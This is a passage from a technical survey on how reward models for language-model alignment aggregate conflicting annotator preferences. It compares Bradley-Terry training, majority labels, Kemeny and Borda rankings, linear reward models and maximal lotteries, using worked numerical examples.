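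Jahan and colleagues scored long answers on nine qualities and found that coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, while conciseness, fluency, factuality, specificity and the use of examples had moderate effects. But their model fits one set of weights to everyone's preferences, so it shows what people care about on average, and we can't tell from it whether they differ in one weight or in several.

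Personalised reward models could answer that question more directly. One common design gives every annotator the same basic reward and adds a few shared components that each annotator weights differently:

$$r_i(y) = r_0(y) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, r_k(y).$$

Here $r_i(y)$ is annotator $i$'s reward for response $y$, $r_0$ is the part everyone shares, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight annotator $i$ gives to component $r_k$. With $K=1$ this is the one-weight model, so the rankings are single-crossing unless there are ties. With $K=2$ the model can produce a cycle, as in the example of the three meanings of "helpful", where an annotator's three weights add up to 1 and so only two can vary freely.

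If a model with $K=2$ predicts new choices much better than one with $K=1$, annotators differ in more than one way. Their majorities may still not form cycles, because the annotators may be balanced around a central point. A small improvement doesn't prove that annotators differ along a single dimension, because the data may contain too few comparisons per person to estimate a second weight.

### A direct test

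A small experiment could test whether annotators have single-crossing preferences. For example, 31 annotators could each rank the same four responses to each of 60 prompts, then rank ten of those sets again a week later. Sorting four responses takes at most five comparisons, so the first round needs at most 9,300 comparisons.

The simplest measure is the number of different rankings for each prompt. A single-crossing profile can contain at most seven, while 31 people ranking at random would produce about 18. But the count can miss small errors. The earlier example with neighbouring swaps never has more than four different rankings, even when the profile isn't single-crossing.

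A more sensitive measure is the share of three-annotator groups that fail the test, out of 4,495 for each prompt. This can miss failures that only show up among four annotators, but Boehmer and Schaar found no election in their data where that happened.

Either figure means little without a comparison. When annotators mostly agree, many groups pass because there is little to disagree about, as in the fighters' rankings. The researchers could simulate annotators who share one true ranking and make random errors at a rate that matches the real level of disagreement. If the real annotators fail much less often than the simulated ones, their disagreements have some structure. The repeated rankings would show how much of the disagreement is lasting and how much is error.

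The hardest question is whether the same line works across prompts. The exact recognition algorithm would reject almost any real dataset, because a single error can be enough for it to reject. The researchers could instead fit the model with $K=1$ to half of the prompts and sort the annotators by their estimated weights. For each pair of responses in the other half, they would count how many annotators would have to change their answer for the preferred response to switch at most once along the line. If that number is no lower than for a random order of the annotators, the line has no predictive value. If it is much lower, and the annotators' positions are unrelated to how often they contradict themselves, they probably differ along a single dimension of taste.

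The experiment would also provide a direct count of majority cycles, which matters more than single-crossing for finding the Kemeny ranking quickly.

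## Training the reward model on the aggregated ranking

Single-crossing rankings make the Kemeny ranking easy to find, but ordinary reward-model training doesn't optimize for it. If a developer trains on every annotator's labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, the reward model's ranking can differ from the median annotator's, and therefore from the Kemeny ranking. To get the Kemeny ranking, the developer has to change the labels or the loss. Even then, a simple reward model may be unable to represent that ranking.

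### Bradley-Terry training and the Borda count

Suppose the reward model can give each response any reward, and all $n$ annotators compare every pair of responses. A response's *Borda score* $B_a$ is the number of these comparisons it wins. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the number of wins that the rewards predict for each response equals the number it actually has:

$$B_a = n\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

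Adding $n/2$ to both sides extends the sum to include $a$ itself, since $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, whose work on paired comparisons predates Bradley and Terry's.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda order is not what the majority wants. Two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. This profile is single-crossing because it contains only two different rankings. The median annotator is one of the three, so the Kemeny ranking is blue, red, green, with a total distance of 4. But red has a Borda score of 7, with two points from each of the first two people and one from each of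 the others, while blue scores 6 and green 2. Bradley-Terry training therefore puts red first, and its ranking of red, blue, green has a total distance of 5.

Solving the equations gives red a reward of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 60% actually prefer blue. It can't match all three votes because the unanimous preference for red over green pulls red's reward up. Reinforcement learning then widens the error, multiplying the odds of red against blue by about 21 when $\beta=10$ in the objective from the introduction.

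Single-crossing preferences don't guarantee that the Borda and Kemeny orders agree, but sometimes they do. In the running example of five annotators with different weights on harmlessness, the Borda scores are 11 for $B$, 9 for $C$, 6 for $A$ and 4 for $D$, so the Borda order matches the Kemeny order.

### Majority labels

A simple remedy is to take a vote on each pair of responses before training and keep only the majority preference. Each response then has one win for every response it beats by majority, so by the same equation the trained reward model ranks responses by Copeland's method. With an odd number of annotators and no majority cycle, this is the Kemeny ranking.

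When the labels contain no cycle, the model can always lower the loss by spreading the rewards further apart, so there is no finite optimum. A small penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r_a^2$ fixes this. The penalty adds $\lambda r_a$ to the right-hand side of the equation, which still increases with the reward, so the order by wins doesn't change. The table shows the rewards for the three colours with $\lambda=0.1$, measured relative to green.

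| Response | Borda score | Reward from all labels | Majority wins | Reward from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 6 | 1.24 | 2 | 3.52 |
| Red | 7 | 1.55 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Majority labels restore the right order but discard the size of each majority. Blue beats red by three votes to two and red beats green unanimously, yet the reward gap is 1.76 for both pairs. The penalty now sets the scale of the rewards, so the developer should choose it together with $\beta$.

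With an even number of annotators, some votes may tie, and the developer can count a tie as half a win for each response. If the profile is single-crossing, a response's total wins then equal the average number of responses that the two middle annotators rank below it. So if both middle annotators prefer one response to another, the preferred response gets a higher reward, as the Kemeny rule requires.

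If the majorities form a cycle, majority labels no longer give the Kemeny ranking. In the earlier example, three annotators rank $abc$, two $bca$ and two $cab$. Each response wins one majority, so all three get the same reward, although $abc$ is the only Kemeny ranking. The developer can instead compute the Kemeny ranking and label every pair to match it. These labels can't form a cycle, so the same fit recovers the ranking exactly. *RRC* similarly ranks a model judge's verdicts before computing rewards.

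### Sparse labels

Majority labels need several votes on each pair, but much preference data has only one. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that standard training already follows majorities in that case. Their result rests on the following assumptions:

- Every pair of responses to a prompt has a label from exactly one annotator.
- Different annotators may label different pairs, and even one annotator's labels may form a cycle.
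- The reward model can give each response any reward.

Under these assumptions, training recovers the ranking if the labels form one, and it puts a response first if that response beats all the others. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, but they call it largely incidental because developers collect one label per pair to save money.

The "majority" in this result is a single person's answer, so we can infer little from the result about what most annotators want. Suppose a randomly chosen person from the colour example labels each pair. Everyone prefers red to green, and blue wins each of its comparisons with probability 0.6.

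| Outcome of three single labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| Blue, red, green (the Kemeny ranking) | 36% |
| Red, blue, green | 24% |
| Red, green, blue | 16% |
| A cycle, with equal rewards for all three | 24% |

The population has no majority cycle, but its labels form a cycle almost a quarter of the time. If one person had ranked all three colours, the labels would never form a cycle and would match the Kemeny ranking 60% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers ranked whole lists, which rules out cycles, but each prompt's ranking then reflects one person's view.

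The result also assumes that the model can treat every prompt separately. Real reward models generalise, and if many prompts pose the same choice, the single labels average back to a 60–40 split. Training then ranks by Borda score again and puts red first. Taking a majority vote on each pair helps only if there are enough votes. If a model gives the same rewards on all these prompts, blue ranks above red when more than two thirds of the labels comparing it with each rival favour it. With three random votes per pair, the majority label favours blue 64.8% of the time, so red still comes first. With five, it favours blue 68.3% of the time, and blue comes first.

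### Linear reward models

So far the model could give any response any reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies a more restricted case, in which each response has a list of $d$ features $x_a$ and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(a) = \langle \theta, x_a\rangle.$$

The reward model keeps a language model's internal representation fixed and trains only a final layer, which computes a weighted sum. The paper assumes that annotators also rank by weighted sums, each with their own weights.

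Linear rewards can express only some rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so the other four of the six rankings are impossible. In general, each pair of responses divides the possible weights into those that favour one response and those that favour the other. With $m$ responses and $d$ features, the $m(m-1)/2$ dividing planes cut the space of weights into at most $m^{O(d)}$ regions, and all weights in a region give the same ranking. Nine responses with two features allow at most 72 of the 362,880 possible rankings.

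A language model's representation has thousands of features, so the nine responses to one prompt will rarely reach this limit. But the same weights must score the responses to every prompt, and a large dataset has far more responses than features.

The majority ranking can be one that no linear reward expresses, even when every annotator's own ranking can be expressed by a linear reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* gives an example with three features and seven responses. Three responses each score 1 on a different feature and 0 on the others, three more are their negatives, and the seventh scores ¼ on all three features. Each of three annotators cares mainly about a different feature, so each ranks the response that scores 1 on that feature first and the seventh response second. The seventh response beats every other by majority, but no weights can put it first. Its reward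 is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the other six responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight. None of the three annotators holds the majority ranking, so the profile is not single-crossing.

### A unanimous preference reversed

Training a linear reward model may not recover the majority ranking, even when a linear reward can express it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that fitting linear rewards with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate two requirements. *Pareto optimality* requires the reward model to agree with every unanimous preference. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires it to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever a linear reward can express that ranking.

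The proof starts with responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose features are $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. It adds near-copies $a'$ and $b'$, each with $\varepsilon$ less of the first feature, and $c'$ at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small positive numbers. A majority ranks the responses

$$a,\ a',\ b,\ b',\ c',\ c,$$

and everyone else ranks them

$$c',\ c,\ b',\ b,\ a',\ a.$$

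All annotators therefore prefer $c'$ to $c$. Suppose two of three annotators are in the majority. If the copies were identical to the originals, the Bradley-Terry fit would have weights of about 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the weights barely change, so the model gives $c'$ a reward of about $-0.47\varepsilon$ and $c$ a reward of 0, which reverses the preference that all three annotators share.

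This profile has only two different rankings, so it is single-crossing. Its Kemeny ranking is the majority's, and a linear reward can express it. Neither single-crossing preferences nor the right choice of features therefore protects a developer who pools all the labels. (The paper prints the majority's weights as $(1,1)$, which would actually rank $c$ above $c'$. Weights of $(1, 2/\delta)$ give the stated ranking, so the theorem stands. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the proof contains an incorrect value that can be corrected.)

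Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to annotator disagreement, which limits the total size of the weights. When annotators disagree, large rewards increase the loss because they make the model confidently wrong about someone's preferences. Within this limit, the fit prioritizes comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. The comparison between $c$ and $c'$ is infrequent and involves only a small difference in features, so the fit gets it wrong.

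Majority labels solve this problem whenever a linear reward can express the majority ranking. Some weights then get every label right, and scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, while any ranking that gets a label wrong keeps the loss above a fixed level. If no linear reward can express the majority ranking, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that every rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote can violate Pareto optimality. It proposes a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies Pareto optimality and returns the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. It runs in polynomial time because it solves on the order of $m^2$ linear programs.

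### Fitting every majority with a linear program

Linear models have one favourable case, which follows from the representative voter theorem. The argument below is a derivation, not a published result. Suppose that:

- there are $n$ annotators, where $n$ is odd, and all of them rank the responses to every prompt;
- each annotator $i$ ranks by a weighted sum with fixed weights $\theta_i$ and has no ties;
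- a single order of the annotators makes the rankings single-crossing on every prompt.

The same annotator $k$ is then the median on every prompt and agrees with the majority about every pair. So for every prompt and every pair in which a majority prefers $a$ to $b$,

$$\langle \theta_k,\, x_a - x_b\rangle > 0.$$

Multiplying $\theta_k$ by a large enough number makes all these differences at least 1. The following linear program therefore has a solution:

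$$\text{find } \theta \text{ such that } \langle \theta,\, x_a - x_b\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every majority label } a \succ b.$$

Any solution agrees with every majority, so it gives a Kemeny ranking for every prompt. The developer doesn't need to know the order of the annotators, their weights or which one is the median. The developer only needs to include the constraints for neighbouring responses in each majority ranking, because adding these together gives the others. With nine responses per prompt, that is eight constraints per prompt instead of 36.

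In the running example, the responses $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ have helpfulness 4, 3, 2 and 0 and harmlessness 0, 2, 3 and 4, and the majority ranking is $BCAD$. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the weights on the two qualities. The constraints are

$$\theta_1-\theta_2 \ge 1, \qquad -2\theta_1+3\theta_2 \ge 1, \qquad 4\theta_1-4\theta_2 \ge 1.$$

The smallest solution is $\theta=(4,3)$, which gives $B$, $C$, $A$ and $D$ rewards of 18, 17, 16 and 12. It weights harmlessness 0.75 times as much as helpfulness, while the median annotator's weight is 0.8. Both weights give the right ranking here, but they would rank a new pair of responses differently if the pair's order switches at a weight of 0.78. The guarantee therefore covers only the responses that annotators ranked.

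A solution may be only weak evidence for the assumptions. If the differences $x_a-x_b$ are linearly independent, which is likely when there are fewer constraints than features, every set of labels has some weights that satisfy it. If the program has no solution, however, at least one assumption is false.

### Orders that differ between prompts

The derivation needs the same median annotator on every prompt. Suppose three annotators give the following weights to three qualities.

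| Annotator | Informative | Supportive | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three prompts have two responses each. On the first prompt, one response is one point more informative and the other is one point more supportive, and annotators 1 and 3 prefer the more informative one. On the second, annotators 1 and 2 prefer the more supportive response to the more actionable one. On the third, annotators 2 and 3 prefer the more actionable response to the more informative one.

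Each prompt has only two responses, so its rankings are automatically single-crossing. But each annotator is outvoted on one of the prompts, so no common order exists. To follow all three majorities, a linear reward would have to weight informativeness above supportiveness, supportiveness above actionability, and actionability above informativeness. These requirements form a Condorcet cycle among qualities instead of responses, so the linear program has no solution. Fitting the majority labels with the Bradley-Terry loss gives the three qualities equal weights, which ties every pair.

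The developer could then use the linear version of the Kemeny rule, which looks for weights that disagree with the annotators as little as possible. This is NP-hard in general because it includes the ordinary Kemeny problem as the special case in which each response has its own feature. Nasipuri and colleagues offer a more practical method. They add a separate adjustment to each response's reward so that the labels can be satisfied, then use a linear program to keep both the adjustments and the linear part's errors small. If the majority preferences contain cycles, they drop enough of those preferences to break them. Only the linear part can score new responses. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, it violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

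Another solution is a reward model whose weights can depend on the prompt. In this example, such a model could follow all three majorities.

### Richer models and balanced data

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem with pooled labels. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their degree-2 example has eight responses and three annotators, two of whom have the same ranking, so the rankings are single-crossing too. They also show that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if the parameters are bounded in size. A developer can always choose a bigger model for a given dataset, but any model of fixed size fails on some dataset.

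In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) identify a drawback of richer features. A coarse representation loses information by treating different responses as the same, while a finer one separates them but can expose preferences that no single reward fits. In their experiments, which included rankings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Single-crossing preferences don't eliminate this problem. The colour example has no majority cycle, but an exact fit would need the log odds of blue over green to equal the log odds of blue over red plus those of red over green. The first two are both 0.41, and the third is infinite.

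Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a remedy in the data, again with linear rewards. If comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and all have the same length, a broad class of convex losses satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two annotators have different directions of preference. Equal coverage isn't enough if the lengths vary, but a developer can equalise them by dividing each difference $x_a-x_b$ by its length. Covering all directions equally may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

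Majority consistency can fail even with such data. Dong and colleagues say the paper shows that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both majority consistency and Pareto optimality, but the paper's theorems establish only Pareto optimality, and only under these idealised conditions.

For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. The loss for a reward gap $t$ in favour of the chosen response is

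$$\log(1+e^{-t}) = -\tfrac{t}{2} + \log\!\big(e^{t/2}+e^{-t/2}\big).$$

The last term is the same for $t$ and $-t$, so it doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose. When comparisons cover all directions equally, it depends only on the size of $\theta$. The remaining term then makes the best $\theta$ point in the direction of

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\theta_i}{\|\theta_i\|},$$

which is the average of the annotators' directions. If every annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, so does this average, which explains Pareto optimality. But majority rule follows the median annotator instead of the average. For the five annotators in the running example, balanced data would give harmlessness a relative weight of 0.84, compared with the median's 0.8. The gap is small here and doesn't change the ranking, but a few annotators with extreme views could widen it.

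### A smooth version of the Kemeny rule

A developer can also keep every label and change the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose a "soft Kemeny" loss. If an annotator chose $y_c$ over $y_r$, the loss is

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{r(y_c)-r(y_r)}{\tau}\right),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number. The loss is near 0 if the model clearly agrees with the annotator and near 1 if it clearly disagrees. As $\tau$ shrinks, the total approaches a count of disagreements, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises. Soft Condorcet Optimization uses the same idea to rank AI systems on leaderboards.

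The table shows how strongly one label pulls on the reward gap when $\tau=1$.

| Reward gap in favour of the chosen response | Pull from Bradley-Terry loss | Pull from soft Kemeny loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In Bradley-Terry training, a label that the model gets badly wrong keeps a large gradient, so outvoted annotators still shift the learned rewards. The soft Kemeny loss has a gradient close to zero on such labels, which is appropriate for a rule that only counts disagreements. But the gradient is also close to zero when the model is badly wrong and the majority is right, so training can be very slow after a bad start.

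An and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches zero, the rewards that minimise the loss can converge only to rewards whose ranking has the fewest disagreements of any ranking the model can express. The theorem assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation, and does not guarantee that training finds the minimum. Training could not do so efficiently in general, because the Kemeny problem is NP-hard.

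With unrestricted rewards, the temperature matters less than the theorem suggests. The sigmoid $\sigma((r_a-r_b)/\tau)$ is the probability that $a$ ranks above $b$ in a random ranking from the earlier Luce model with weights $e^{r/\tau}$, so the total loss is the expected total distance from such a ranking to the annotators' rankings. This expected distance is at least the Kemeny minimum, and spacing the rewards far enough apart in the Kemeny order brings it arbitrarily close to that minimum at any temperature.

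Single-crossing preferences also make training easier. Summed over annotators, the pull on each pair favours the majority's choice and is proportional to the majority margin. If $n$ is odd and there is no cycle, one response beats all the others, so the total pull on its reward is always upward. Training therefore can't settle on any finite set of rewards that puts the responses in the wrong order, although it can become very slow. Another response's reward can still rise faster for a while. In the colour example, if all rewards start equal, red leads at first because the total initial pulls rank the colours in the same order as their Borda scores. Blue overtakes red only after green has fallen well behind, so stopping early could leave red wrongly on top.

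An and colleagues tested the soft Kemeny loss on synthetic preferences among 5, 7 and 9 alternatives, with a separate reward for each. It came substantially closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. When the preferences came from a mixture of groups and one alternative beat all the others, the soft Kemeny loss always ranked that alternative first, while Bradley-Terry often failed to. Bradley-Terry also stayed far from the Kemeny ranking when the preferences followed a single scale of utility. This is surprising because the Borda and Kemeny rankings should be the same in that case if the chance of winning a comparison rises with the difference in utility. Some of the gap may therefore come from sampling noise or poor optimisation rather than the choice of rule. The experiments involved no language models or human annotators.

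The paper's other new loss is meant to imitate Copeland's method, which ignores the size of majorities. But the loss adds up individual labels, so a five-to-zero vote still counts five times as much as a three-to-two vote. In the limit of sharp decisions and a vanishing penalty, this loss also minimises disagreements, as the Kemeny rule does. A developer who wants Copeland's method should take the majority label for each pair before training.

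### Whether to follow the majority

All of these methods assume that the reward model should follow majorities, which some researchers dispute. The colour example shows what is at stake.

| Rule | Result when three rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, or majority labels | Blue first |
| Borda, or standard training | Red first |
| Maximal lottery | Always blue |
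| Random dictatorship | Blue 60% of the time, red 40% |

Critics of majority rule object that it lets a bare majority decide everything. Hollender and Kraiczy note that if 51% of votes come from people with one set of weights and 49% from people with another, majority consistency requires the model to adopt the first set completely, and a two-point shift in opinion would reverse this. They question whether that is desirable and point to the *squared Kemeny* rule, which minimises the sum of squared distances and so behaves more like an average. In the running example, this sum is 25 for the median annotator's ranking $BCAD$ and 24 for both $CBAD$ and $BCDA$, which are each a step closer to the most cautious annotator's ranking.

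Defenders of majority rule can reply that the median's insensitivity is useful. An average gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, while the median choice is harder to manipulate when preferences are single-crossing. The median also changes little if a few annotators are careless.

The case for Borda is that it finds compromises. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. A company with one chatbot for everyone might reasonably want that. The classic objection is that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

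A more serious practical problem is that Borda scores depend on which other responses are on the list. If someone adds a near-copy of blue that everyone ranks just below it, blue scores 11 and red 9, so blue now comes first. The vote between red and blue hasn't changed, and neither has the Kemeny order of the original three. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this can easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. The weighting largely fixes the problem, but the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

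A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the responses instead of ranking them, chosen so that no other assignment beats it in a majority vote, on average. In a Condorcet cycle of three responses with equal margins, each response gets probability one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends this as a target for training, partly because standard training can put a majority's favourite second. Halpern and colleagues compare the highest achievable average utility with the average utility a method delivers. They report that if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, maximal lotteries have the lowest possible worst-case ratio between the two, up to lower-order terms. This ratio grows in proportion to how sharply annotators respond to differences in utility, while the known upper bound for standard training without a KL penalty grows with the square of that sharpness.

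Minority groups may see little difference between a maximal lottery and majority rule. If one response beats every other in pairwise majority votes, the lottery always chooses it. With single-crossing preferences and an odd number of annotators, the median annotator's favourite is always such a response, so the lottery never randomises. Supporters of the lottery can answer that it is meant only to avoid breaking cycles arbitrarily, not to represent minorities.

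Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model's answers to reflect the size of each group. The simplest way is *random dictatorship*, which picks an annotator at random and gives their favourite response. It can't be computed from pairwise votes alone. Suppose half of the annotators rank $abc$ and half $cba$ in one profile, while half rank $bac$ and half $cab$ in another. Both profiles are single-crossing and split every pair evenly, but $a$ is the favourite of half the annotators in the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are compatible with the votes and guarantee each group at least a certain fraction of its share. A developer with complete rankings can count the favourites instead.

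The main objection to proportional methods is that some annotators' support for a response doesn't always justify giving it to users. If 5% of annotators prefer a dangerous answer, random dictatorship gives it to 5% of users. Kim and colleagues' definition also considers only each annotator's favourite, so it ignores a compromise that everyone ranks second. They partly address these objections with an adjustable version of their method, which can shift probability towards a response that beats all the others.

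Majority labels make it harder to train a model to give answers in proportion to annotators' preferences. Xiao and colleagues propose that if three annotators prefer one of two responses and two prefer the other, the model should give the first response 60% of the time. Rewards fitted to all five labels preserve this split, because the difference between the rewards is the log odds of the vote. Once the developer replaces the five labels with the majority's choice, a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one.
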